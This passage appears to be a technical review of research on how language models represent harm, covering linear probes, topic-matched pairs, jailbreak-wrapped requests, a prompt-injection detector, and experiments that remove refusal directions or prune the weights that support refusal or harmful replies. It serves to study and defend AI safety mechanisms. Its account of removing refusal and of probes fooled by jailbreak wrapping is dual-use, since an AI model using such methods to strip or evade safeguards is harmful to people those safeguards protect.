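where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. By this measure, the distance falls from 4.1 to 0.7 in Llama and from 4.4 to 1.5 in the largest Qwen model. Roughly a fifth to a third of the original separation survives.

The gap between the last two columns shows where some of the rest went. The probes nearly always score a harmful request above its own twin, but often below somebody else's harmless request. That happens if each pair has an offset of its own, which raises or lowers both members together. Write a request's score as t + δ·harm + e, where t is the pair's offset, δ is the effect of harm and e is noise. Ordering the two members of a pair cancels t, but comparing requests from different pairs doesn't. Under the bell-curve assumption, the offset's share of the variance among requests with the same label is

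1 − (Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(share of pairs in the right order))²

This comes to about 69% for Llama and 46% for the largest Qwen model. Much of what these probes measure is therefore something the twins share, such as their topic or the general form of the request. But harm, or something that goes with it, also has a separate effect.

The last two rows of the table count against the simplest sceptical view, that the activation probes learned only vocabulary. Word counts separate AdvBench from XSTest's safe questions almost as well as activations do, but they perform close to chance on the matched pairs. The activation probes would be expected to fall just as far if they had learned only vocabulary, and they did not. Two of the models, Llama and the smaller Qwen, were abliterated versions, so whatever signal remains after matching doesn't depend on an intact refusal direction.

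However, the pairs are not matched perfectly. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, those using word counts reached an AUROC of about 0.955, against 0.98 or more for those using activations. The harmful and legitimate requests must therefore differ in wording in some regular way. A language model asked to draft the legitimate version of a request about malware may well use words such as "analyse" or "detect". An automated judge's labels matched Schwarz's harm labels for 94.2% of the requests, but it rated only 72.1% of the pairs as having a similar request form. The remaining harm signal could partly be a response to professional tone.

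### A better way to find the direction

Schwarz also tried a "whitened" version of the difference in means, which gives less weight to directions in which requests vary a lot anyway. In its standard form, this direction is

v = Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

where Σ records how much the activations vary, and vary together, along each coordinate. In the toy model, the difference in means was (4, 1), mostly topic. Suppose that the requests on each side cover many topics, with a standard deviation of 4 along the topic axis and 0.5 along the harm axis. Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives (4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4), which lies within four degrees of the true harm axis.

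Schwarz fitted this direction to a broader collection of about 3,000 requests, in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. None of the 70 pairs were used in the fitting, but the direction ranked every pair correctly in all three models tested, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974. This is the strongest evidence here for a harm signal that doesn't depend on topic. However, the comparison changes several things at once, including the training prompts, the chat template and the way of averaging over tokens, and Schwarz doesn't attribute the result to any one of them. Schwarz also screened the collection for copies of the test requests but not for paraphrases.

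The results gave weaker support to the prediction that a single threshold would work for all topics. With thresholds set on the broader collection, this direction and a related one flagged 87% to 97% of the harmful requests among the 70 pairs and 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they flagged only 5% to 14% of the harmless requests but as few as 56% of the harmful ones.

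Other evidence also indicates that the signal shrinks but does not disappear. In GPT-OSS, as described earlier, a direction built from matched pairs still separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found that the difference between harmful and harmless activations in one 2-billion-parameter model shrank about tenfold once the topics matched. In the toy model, a tenfold drop would make the topic axis about ten times as long as the harm axis, instead of four times. The two findings are compatible because a short axis can still separate the two classes cleanly if requests vary little along it for other reasons.

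### Expert questions in biology and chemistry

Topic matters most in practice where specialists use the same vocabulary as people who want to do harm. For example, a virologist's ordinary questions contain many of the same terms as a request for help with a biological weapon.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* addresses this problem in open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One of its test sets has biology conversations that break the rules on dangerous content and others that don't. In chemistry, the harmful conversations are about chemical weapons, and most of the harmless material comes from public collections of scientific questions and texts. This keeps the broad subject roughly constant, although the harmful and harmless examples aren't matched pairs.

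Earlier probes raised false alarms on harmless expert conversations, even though their training data included plenty of harmless biology. The researchers attribute this to how those probes combined evidence: each conversation has one label but thousands of tokens, and the probes relied on the few highest-scoring tokens, which were often just technical terms. The new probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens and classifies the conversation by its eight highest-scoring windows, so a single alarming word can't decide the result. With false alarms held at 1%, it caught about 1.36 times as many harmful conversations as strong earlier probes did.

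That improvement suggests that the activations contained information about harm that the earlier probes had missed, spread over more text than a technical term. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises harm independently of phrasing, because many of the harmful conversations came from deliberate attempts to get around safety measures and so differ from exam questions in form as well as purpose.

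### Alarming words in harmless questions

In the four results below, harm probes wrongly flag from almost none to a large majority of XSTest's safe questions.

| Probe | Training prompts | Activations used | Threshold | Safe questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, five models | AdvBench and Alpaca | Maximum over the prompt, best validation layer | Catches about 95% of AdvBench | 0% to 1.2% |
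| Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, one model | AdvBench and Alpaca | Last token, best validation layer | Probability of 0.5 | 12% |
| Kwon, retrained | A wider mix of harmful prompts | As above | As above | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | A harmful set and an everyday set | Last token, last layer | The classifier's own boundary | 40% to 80% |

Wang and colleagues' use of the last layer may explain part of the spread in results, since the other probes used layers that had done well in validation. The training prompts seem to matter more, because Kwon's two results differ by 52 percentage points, apparently due to the training data alone. One possible reason is that a probe trained on many harmful questions could flag XSTest's prompts because they are questions, which a probe trained on AdvBench's commands would be unlikely to do.

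The type of classifier mattered little in Schwarz's experiments, where three alternatives to the difference in means flagged none of the safe questions. The threshold may matter a great deal, because AdvBench prompts score so high that a threshold set to catch 95% of them can leave nearly all other prompts below it, harmful or not. Kwon's first probe gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97 but XSTest's unsafe questions only 0.49. Its 12% false-alarm rate therefore came with many missed harmful questions. The probe separated XSTest's safe and unsafe questions with an AUROC of 0.79.

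Tsatsos avoided much of this mismatch by training on XSTest itself. Each test held out one type of safe question and its unsafe counterparts from training, so the probe couldn't rely on having learned that "kill" is harmless in questions about computers. In four base models, the probes achieved AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the held-out types, while the best text-only classifier achieved 0.73. The activations therefore contain a signal that distinguishes killing a person from killing a process and carries over to other alarming words. That signal could still be topic, because the safe and unsafe questions usually differ in topic too. On OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts are designed to resemble toxic ones, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64.

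The behavioural evidence is similar. Kwon found that a small chat model's refusals depended more on harm (regression weight 5.12) than on alarming words (2.20).

Schwarz's probes provide the most useful comparison because the same probes, with the same thresholds, flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions but at least 69% of harmless requests that shared their subject and general form with a harmful one. Alarming words alone rarely triggered the probes, and XSTest contains few harmless requests that match a harmful one so closely.

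### The same disguise around different requests

Phrasing can be held fixed too. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in the same kinds of jailbreak wrapping. They tested 15 open chat models of up to 32 billion parameters, beginning with Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built on the harm signal at the end of the instruction. For each model, they added the share of harmful requests that Latent Guard passed to the share of harmless ones it flagged. A coin flip would give a total of 1, and Latent Guard's totals ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, had a total of 0.50, so the text must contain much of the information that Latent Guard missed.

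Latent Guard uses very little training data and compares activations with two averages, which handles topic and phrasing poorly. Mishra and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. On a larger test set, which included these disguised requests and other reworded prompts, the probes reached a typical AUROC of 0.809. A classifier trained on the same prompts, but using representations from a small general-purpose text model, reached 0.794. For most purposes, then, the chat models' activations were little more useful for detecting harm than the small model's representations.

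The one clear exception was harmful requests that came with an argument making them sound legitimate. On these, the probes' AUROC was about 0.11 higher than the text-based classifier's, and it was higher in all 15 models. This is the kind of advantage one would expect if a chat model judges what a request is for, but it appeared only with the larger training set.

The probes' success with alarming but harmless prompts was less encouraging, because a probe that had become less sensitive to alarming words still responded strongly to another surface cue, jailbreak wrapping. Mishra and colleagues made the alarming prompts by replacing one or two words in Alpaca instructions with violent or criminal-sounding ones, roughly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues had done. Probes with enough training data learned to let these prompts pass. But at a threshold chosen for these prompts, the linear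 probe at the end of the instruction flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, while the models themselves refused 4%.

### An experiment that could decide between the views

Schwarz keeps the topic fixed, though some details of the phrasing vary. XSTest keeps the alarming words fixed while the topic changes, and the wrapped requests use the same wrapper for different topics. A stronger experiment would vary topic, harmfulness and phrasing independently, with a harmful and a harmless version of every topic in each phrasing. With two topics and two phrasings, that makes eight prompts.

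| Topic | Phrasing | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Question | How do I copy the saved passwords off my old laptop? | How do I copy the saved passwords off my colleague's laptop? |
| Computing | Command | Write a program that copies the saved passwords off my old laptop. | Write a program that copies the saved passwords off my colleague's laptop. |
| Cooking | Question | What can I stir into my flatmate's soup so that she gets more iron? | What can I stir into my flatmate's soup so that she falls ill? |
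| Cooking | Command | Suggest something to stir into my flatmate's soup so that she gets more iron. | Suggest something to stir into my flatmate's soup so that she falls ill. |

A model can tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one only if their wording differs, but the words that distinguish them can vary by topic. In the computing prompts, only the harmful versions mention another person. In the cooking prompts, every version does, so a detector that had learned to look for mentions of another person would flag them all, including the harmless ones.

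For this reason, whole topics should be left out of training and used only for testing. *CG-Probes* (2026) describes a similar approach to grading hospital patients' queries. Questions about liver metastases and questions about parking are easy to tell apart on any grading scale, so a probe could predict the grade from the topic. To prevent this, the researchers paired each query with a higher-grade one on the same topic and assigned each cluster of topics entirely to training, validation or testing.

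A harm probe trained in this way would give each test prompt a score, which a regression could break down as

score = a_k + (b + d_k)·harm + c·phrasing + noise

Here a_k is the offset for topic k, b is the average effect of harm over all topics, d_k is the amount by which its effect in topic k differs from that average, and c is the effect of phrasing. The three views predict different results for topics that the probe has never seen:

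| Result on unseen topics | A judgement of harm of its own | Mostly wording and topic | Built from topic-specific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of harm (b) | Large | Near zero | Small in early layers, larger in later ones |
| Differences between topics (d_k) | Small | No more than noise | Large, favouring topics whose dangers resemble those in training |
| Comparison with a classifier that sees only the text | Clearly better | No better | Better mainly where the dangers are related |

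Schwarz's results suggest a positive b and large offsets, which fit the third view somewhat better than the other two. The results can't establish which view is correct, because AdvBench covers many kinds of crime and probably overlaps with the topics of the matched pairs.

The experiment would need many topics, even if that meant fewer prompts in each. Tsatsos had only eight groups of question types, and any two training sets shared six of their seven groups, so the results were less independent than those of eight separate tests would be. A few hundred prompts spread over 40 topics would show more about unfamiliar topics than thousands spread over five.

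The experiment also needs to control for refusal, because a probe could succeed by detecting that the model is about to refuse. Testing base models would help, as would separately analysing the pairs in which a chat model answers both prompts or refuses both. If the probe still scored the harmful prompt in those pairs higher on topics absent from its training data, neither the topic nor the model's decision to refuse could explain the difference.

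## Is there one harm signal across topics, or many?

If harm recognition doesn't depend on topic, a harm direction fitted to requests about hacking should also pick out harmful requests about cooking. Some researchers test this by applying one topic's direction to prompts about another and counting the errors. Others fit a direction to each topic and measure the angles between the directions. For the same model, one test can suggest a single harm signal while the other suggests several.

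Suppose that the difference between a harmful and a harmless request on topic k is g + s_k, where g is the same for every topic and s_k is specific to topic k. Suppose also that all these components have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The directions for any two topics then have a cosine of 1/2, so they lie 60 degrees apart. If we scale the hacking direction to length 1 and project requests onto it, a harmful cooking request scores 0.71 higher than its harmless counterpart, compared with 1.41 for a hacking request. Half the usual gap is enough to separate harmful cooking requests from harmless ones if requests vary little along that direction for other reasons. One researcher could therefore correctly report a universal harm signal because the hacking direction also works on cooking, while another could correctly report a separate signal for each topic because the directions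 are 60 degrees apart.

### Fifty-five probes that nearly agree

The most striking evidence for a single signal comes from Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They fitted a separate linear probe to each of 55 subtypes of harm from CatQA, a collection of harmful questions. The subtypes range from weapons and racial hatred to employment scams. They trained each probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to separate ten harmful prompts from ten Alpaca prompts.

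A probe's weights form a direction, and 55 directions could in principle spread out over 55 dimensions. They are "low-rank" if they nearly fit into far fewer. Singular value decomposition measures this by finding the line that captures as much of the directions' total squared length as possible, then the best line perpendicular to the first, and so on. If σ_k² is the squared length captured by line k, the effective rank is the smallest K for which

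(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 in every layer but one, meaning that the 55 vectors lie almost along the same line in those layers. A replication in Qwen2-7B gave a similar result, but only with a threshold below 0.95.

It is less clear that the line represents harm. CatQA also includes tax planning and retirement planning, presumably because companies' policies restricted personal financial advice, and accuracy hardly differed between subtypes. A direction that works as well for tax planning as for weapons may be detecting something other than harm. Shah and colleagues also listed the words that their probes scored highest in samples of web text. The top ten for weapons at layer 16 and the top ten for data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman".

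The probes were about 90% accurate on familiar data but only 60% to 65% accurate on unfamiliar data, where guessing would score 50%. The unfamiliar data consisted of 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school maths problems, and each prompt's score was the highest that any of the 55 probes gave it. The main problem was harmful prompts that all 55 probes missed, which is easier to understand if the probes are nearly copies of one another. Taking the highest score should have made false alarms more likely, since a single probe can trigger one. The test doesn't measure transfer from one topic to another, because it never applies one subtype's probe to a different subtype.

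Two further results complicate the idea of a single signal. After deleting each probe's direction from the activations, Shah and colleagues trained new probes, which were still about 87% accurate. So the agreement among the original probes doesn't mean that the model holds the information in only one place. When the researchers deleted the dominant direction while the model ran, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts went from 89% to 91%, so either refusal doesn't depend on this direction or the model has other copies of the information.

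### The shared-baseline problem

All 55 probes had the same harmless comparison, and this alone can make directions look alike. The effect is easiest to see with differences in means. Let m_k be the average activation for harm subtype k and b the average for the everyday prompts, so that the direction for subtype k is

v_k = m_k − b

Now suppose the subtypes have nothing in common. The averages m₁ to m₅₅ and b are all perpendicular and have length 1. For any two subtypes j and k, the only nonzero term in v_j · v_k is b · b, which is 1. Each direction has length √2, so the cosine between them is 1/2. Because b has been subtracted from every average, unrelated subtypes appear to be 60 degrees apart, whereas random directions would be close to 90 degrees apart.

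A cosine of 1/2 isn't enough for an effective rank of 1. If each direction consists of a shared part of length g and a perpendicular part of length t that belongs to one subtype, the best line captures this share of the squared length:

(55g² + t²) / (55(g² + t²))

The share reaches 0.95 when g is about 4.3 times t, so the CatQA prompts must have a lot in common that the Alpaca prompts lack. That could be harm, but it could also be their question form, since CatQA consists of questions and Alpaca largely of commands. Any oddity in the ten Alpaca prompts would also affect all 55 directions.

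The common property can be as trivial as a missing full stop, as in AdvBench. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the harm direction ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the instruction's last token explained how prompts scored on the direction. Splitting those harmful instructions by topic would probably have produced directions that agreed well, partly because they all detected a missing full stop.

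The choice of baseline can greatly change how similar two directions appear. *The Pain Axis* (2026) compares directions for pain, fear and negative emotion in general. With neutral sentences as the common baseline, one of the pain directions had cosines of 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. With a pool of control sentences that included fear and negative emotion as the baseline, the cosines fell to 0.08 and 0.14. Both baselines are valid, but the neutral one keeps what unpleasant states have in common, while the pooled one removes most of it. Similarly, an everyday baseline keeps whatever separates all harmful prompts from everyday ones, whether or not that is harm.

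Successful transfer is ambiguous in the same way. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a direction for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The direction detected an unfamiliar style of attack with 96% accuracy. But it also flagged 98% of cases in which the same wrapper carried a harmless instruction, so it mostly tracked the presence of an instruction in an unexpected place. The activations also contained a signal closer to harm. When the researchers kept the wrapper the same and tested goals that were not in the fitting data, malicious and harmless goals still separated well, with an average score of 0.97 across a range of layers. The score was 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects.

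### Seven categories over the course of training

In the exploratory OLMo report whose steering results were discussed earlier, Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions through 39 saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. They used seven categories: discrimination, drugs, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Most categories had 1,000 harmful training prompts and an equal number of Alpaca prompts for comparison. The Alpaca prompts were not matched to the harmful ones by topic, and the shared-baseline problem applies here too.

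The layout of the categories was already visible before training. The directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight group, privacy lay furthest away, and hate speech and discrimination fell in between. A network with random weights has no concept of crime, so this layout must come from the words and form of the prompts. The directions also detected harmful prompts at this stage, with AUROCs of around 0.9. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary reduced these early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum.

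Training changed the relations between the categories, mostly within the first 100,000 steps, after which they stayed fairly stable. Some of what the model learned was probably about content. Maruyama and Pace also tested the directions on the prompts in which Wang and colleagues had replaced bombs with bread. Performance on these prompts was close to chance in the untrained network and rose over training, though the rise could reflect topic as well as harm.

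The largest change in the directions came between the base model and the first chat version. All seven rotated in much the same way, which suggests a general reorganisation of the model's activations rather than a separate change for each harm category. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to a general harm direction built from all the categories, but the seven never merged. This stage of training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse some of them, so safety training may not be responsible for the change. A rotation also doesn't have to destroy the old signal. Tsatsos found that probes fitted to base models remained about as accurate on later versions even though the harm direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

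Each category's similarity to the general harm direction also needs a separate baseline, because each category supplies a seventh of the data used to compute that direction. Seven perpendicular directions of equal length would each have a cosine of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with their average, so a moderate cosine with the general direction doesn't prove that the categories share anything.

### A harmless set for every category

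Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, gave each category its own harmless prompts instead of using a shared baseline. They built 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of CatQA's 11 broad categories and tested three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One pair matches a request for a virus that deletes files with a request for a tool that backs them up.

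Park and colleagues computed a general harm direction from another 100 pairs, drawn from all the categories. They then removed this direction from each category's own direction, which left a residual perpendicular to the general one.

If harm were a single signal and the categories differed only in topic, these residuals should contain no harm signal. Park and colleagues tested this by adding the residuals to the activations of everyday instructions and asking the models whether the request could cause harm, the same question used in Zhao and colleagues' inversion test. The residuals for hate and violence and for adult content made all three models answer "Certainly" much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, including malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The order of the categories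 was similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

So some categories appear to have a harm signal of their own. For adult content, though, topic and harm may be impossible to separate. The sample pair contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one, so the residual could represent sexual content, which the models may treat as harmful in itself. The experiment also doesn't show how much of each category's direction is specific to that category. Park and colleagues rescaled every residual to a common strength before adding it, so a tiny residual would have been added at the same strength as a large one.

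The residuals' effects on refusal were less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless instructions. The residual for illegal activity raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless instructions.

Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests how one general harm signal and many category-specific ones could coexist. They added a category's residual at a single layer, where it is perpendicular to the general harm direction by construction, and measured how closely activations at later layers matched the general direction. For most categories, the match improved more than it did when they added random perpendicular directions. The later layers evidently turn some category-specific information into the general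 signal, as one would expect if models build the judgement of harm from topic-specific features. Some of the improvement could reflect an upcoming refusal rather than a judgement of harm, because they kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

### Harmful text and unsafe actions

The clearest case of two separate directions involves different kinds of danger rather than different topics. An AI agent can do damage without anyone writing a harmful sentence, for instance by making a payment when the user only asked it to review an invoice. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared the directions for such unsafe tool use and for openly harmful content in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that their cosine similarity was close to zero in most layers.

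A cosine near zero can also be a symptom of bad measurement. If a direction is mostly noise, it will be nearly perpendicular to everything, including a second estimate of itself. Jiao and Anderson therefore split the pairs for each risk into two halves, fitted a direction to each half and compared them. These repeat estimates agreed with cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. If r_a and r_b are the repeat agreements for two directions, then roughly

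measured cosine = true cosine × √(r_a × r_b)

With agreement of 0.81 for both, two identical directions would have a measured cosine of about 0.81, so noise can't explain a result near zero.

This control doesn't rule out differences between the datasets. The 180 pairs for tool use come from a benchmark where the messages and the agent's final action are identical within each pair, and only the tool's description differs. In one unsafe version, the tool's username and password fields are named "u" and "p", with no explanation. The 258 pairs for harmful content come from simulated conversations. In the published example, the safe agent declines, while the unsafe one explains how to turn a drone into a weapon. The direction for harmful content may therefore contain some refusal as well as harm.

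Jiao and Anderson tested this on a third benchmark that contains both risks. They removed the direction that separates all unsafe examples from harmless ones, then fitted a detector to each risk. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own risk but 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. The low figures are weaker evidence of separate signals than they seem, because removing the direction could itself push them below 0.5. If that direction was a difference in means, it was a weighted average of the two risks' own directions. Removing it leaves two remainders whose weighted sum is zero, so they point in opposite directions, and each detector will tend to rank the other risk's unsafe examples below harmless ones. The higher figures do show that the two risks differ in more than strength. But a badly labelled password field is very different from a request for poison, so the result is little help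 in judging whether poison and malware share a signal.

### Many signals early, fewer later

The number of signals seems to depend partly on the layer. The classifier for ten harm categories worked at the first layer, but a general harm signal appears in later layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts have almost no projection onto a harm direction until about layer 8, after which the projection rises steadily to 0.4 or more. The same pattern appeared across harm categories and in three other model families.

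Any comparison between categories has to use directions from the same layer, because even one category's direction changes between layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the direction for self-harm rotates substantially between a model's early and late layers.

Zhao and colleagues observed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harm directions vary between categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Models may therefore recognise different kinds of harm separately but refuse them all in a similar way. The choice of token could also produce this pattern, because they read harm at the last token of the instruction, which can differ with the subject, and refusal at the end of the chat template, where the token is always the same. Different types of harmful output also seem to depend on some of the same weights. Orgad,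 Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that removing weights identified from one type of harm reduced harmful output of other types.

A single direction often separates typical harmful requests from everyday ones well, though part of what it detects isn't harm. Individual harm categories also have their own components, some of which feed into the general signal in later layers. Nobody has yet measured the size of the shared part under fair conditions. That would require matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests for every topic, cosines between the resulting directions at each layer, and repeat estimates of each direction to show how high those cosines could have been.

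## Can harm recognition be changed while knowledge of the topic stays intact?

To find out whether a model could lose its judgement of harm and keep its knowledge of the topic, a researcher has to damage one ability and then test both, as in the kind of deletion experiment outlined in the first section. Probes and directions can't show this.

In two experiments already described, Zhao and colleagues used steering to change models' answers about whether a request was harmful, and Yeo and colleagues weakened refusal features by suppressing features for particular dangers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that deleting a harm direction from two running models of 7 and 8 billion parameters cut refusals of harmful requests from about 94% to 60%. The drop was this large only when the direction was deleted near the layer where the harm signal rises most steeply. Deleting it at an early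 or late layer lowered refusals by 5 to 8 percentage points. The direction therefore influences refusal, but the drop in refusals doesn't show whether the models kept their knowledge of the topic.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes an experiment that separates harm recognition from refusal. The researchers disabled the attention heads responsible for refusals, then added a harm-recognition direction with a scaling factor of up to 20, but refusals did not increase. With those heads working, adding the same direction made the model refuse instructions but gave stories darker themes. Judging a request harmful wouldn't obviously make a story darker, so the direction may also encode some subject matter.

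### Pruning the weights behind harmful replies

Orgad and colleagues edited the weights themselves, so their experiments bear on the strongest sense of "separable", in which two abilities depend on different weights. Their main models were chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They first collected harmful replies to AdvBench prompts from copies of the models in which they had disabled refusal. For each prompt and reply, the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reply. Each weight W then receives the score

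I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

averaged over all the replies. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −I(W). Take a weight of 0.5 where the slope ∂L/∂W is −0.2. Its score is −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful reply about 10% less likely. The most negative scores therefore mark the weights that do most to support harmful replies.

Many of those weights also support ordinary replies. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on harmless Alpaca examples, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction may be worth keeping. If H(q) is the top fraction q of weights for harmful replies and B(p) is the top fraction p for harmless ones, they set to zero only

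H(q) − B(p)

which is every weight in the first set that isn't also in the second.

The intervention removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The models then produced much less harmful output when tested with a range of attacks designed to get round refusals. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect, so the result depends on which weights are removed. Some harmful output remained, however. In the hardest test, Llama's average harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

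Most scores on general benchmarks dropped little, if at all, and the largest losses were in following instructions. Orgad and colleagues chose p and q using accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, so that accuracy was preserved partly because they selected for it. This doesn't apply to the mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks.

### Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting

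The pruned models could no longer write much harmful text. Orgad and colleagues then measured how well the models could still refuse harmful requests, explain why such requests are harmful, and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a request is harmful. The harmless prompts in the yes-or-no test were artificially generated counterparts of the harmful ones.

| Ability | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-14B before | After |
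|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing harmful text (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Explaining the harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Calling harmful prompts harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Calling harmless prompts harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content is separate from understanding it. The first four rows largely support this, although Qwen's explanations got noticeably worse. The last row supports it less well, because the pruned Llama still recognised every harmful prompt but now also called almost a third of the harmless counterparts harmful. If these counterparts resemble the originals in topic, as the word suggests, the model had become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones on similar topics, which requires recognising harm and not just the topic.

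The pruned models refused nearly every request to explain a harm, so Orgad and colleagues supplied the first few words of the answer for every row in the table except refusal. The models still had the knowledge, but they wouldn't normally have expressed it.

The results for producing harmful text and refusing requests come closer to the double dissociation described earlier. Removing the weights for harmful production left refusal intact. Removing weights that support refusal cut the refusal rate from 85% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 4% in Qwen2.5-14B, and both models then produced more harmful text. The weights for the two abilities are also spread differently across layers. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers was as effective as pruning them throughout the model. Pruning harmful-production weights in half the layers was enough in Llama, but no block of half the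 layers was enough in either Qwen model.

### Removing the yes-or-no judgement

In the experiment that bears most directly on harm recognition, Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the model's ability to detect harm. They succeeded in Qwen2.5-14B but not in Llama. The table gives the Qwen model's results after each kind of pruning.

| Weights removed | Calls harmful prompts harmful | Calls harmless prompts harmful | Explanation (1 to 5) | TriviaQA |
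|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 5.0 | 69% |
| For detecting harm | 0% | 0% | 4.5 | 66% |
| For explaining harm | 99% | 0% | 3.7 | 70% |
| For refusing, small set | 63% | 0% | 3.7 | 69% |
| For refusing, much larger set | 18% | 12% | 2.4 | 64% |

The second row suggests that Qwen lost its ability to judge whether a request is harmful while keeping its knowledge of the dangers. It no longer identified any harmful prompt, but it lost only 3 points on TriviaQA and could still explain the dangers of a request nearly as well as before. In the explanation task, the model is told that the request is harmful and has to explain why, so it can use what it knows about the subject without first judging whether the request is harmful.

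Another possible explanation is that the model answers "no" to everything because it can no longer produce the word "yes". Orgad and colleagues probably chose these weights using only harmful prompts. If so, nearly every answer in the sample was "yes", and weights that only promote that word would have scored highly. The same pruning lowered the model's average on a group of reasoning and language benchmarks from 66% to 51%, and that group appears to include yes-or-no questions. A better experiment would choose the weights using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and switch which answer means "harmful" half of the time.

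In Llama, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together as Orgad and colleagues removed more weights. They infer that harm detection in this model is entangled with its basic language abilities. When they removed the weights for explanation, Llama still answered 67% of trivia questions correctly, against 68% before, but its explanations became largely incoherent, and it correctly classified only 17% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones. Since it failed on harmless prompts too, the removal seems more likely to have damaged how Llama handles sensitive subjects, or questions about harm, than its judgement of harm alone.

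Removing refusal weights can impair a model's judgement of harm, as the last two rows of the table show. When Orgad and colleagues did this, Qwen began to call harmful prompts harmless, while Llama called 39% or 63% of harmless prompts harmful, depending on the method. After the more aggressive pruning, Qwen also gave fluent but absurd explanations, such as objecting to a request to pirate software because the phrase might refer to games about pirates. These results complicate Llorente-Saguer's finding that probes could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after the refusal direction was removed, which suggested that harm recognition doesn't need refusal. Information about harm may well remain in the pruned models' activations, but the models no longer use it properly when asked to judge a prompt.

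### Harmful text and factual knowledge

Orgad and colleagues also tried to do the reverse, removing general knowledge while sparing the ability to produce harmful text. They used answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions to score the model's weights, then pruned the weights that mattered most for those answers. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful text declined roughly in step with factual accuracy.

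They present this as a control. Success with harmful text would mean little if the method could cleanly remove any ability, and its failure with facts shows that it can't. This is fair, but it leaves only half of a double dissociation, because the method can remove harmful production while keeping factual knowledge but can't do the reverse. Harmful production may just be more fragile, or it may depend on factual knowledge, as one would expect, since writing a working virus takes some knowledge of computers.

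TriviaQA is also a poor measure of what a model knows about dangerous subjects. The other benchmarks include specialist exam questions, but an average over dozens of subjects could hide a serious loss in one of them. These experiments don't show whether a model that can no longer write malware would still pass an exam in computer security.

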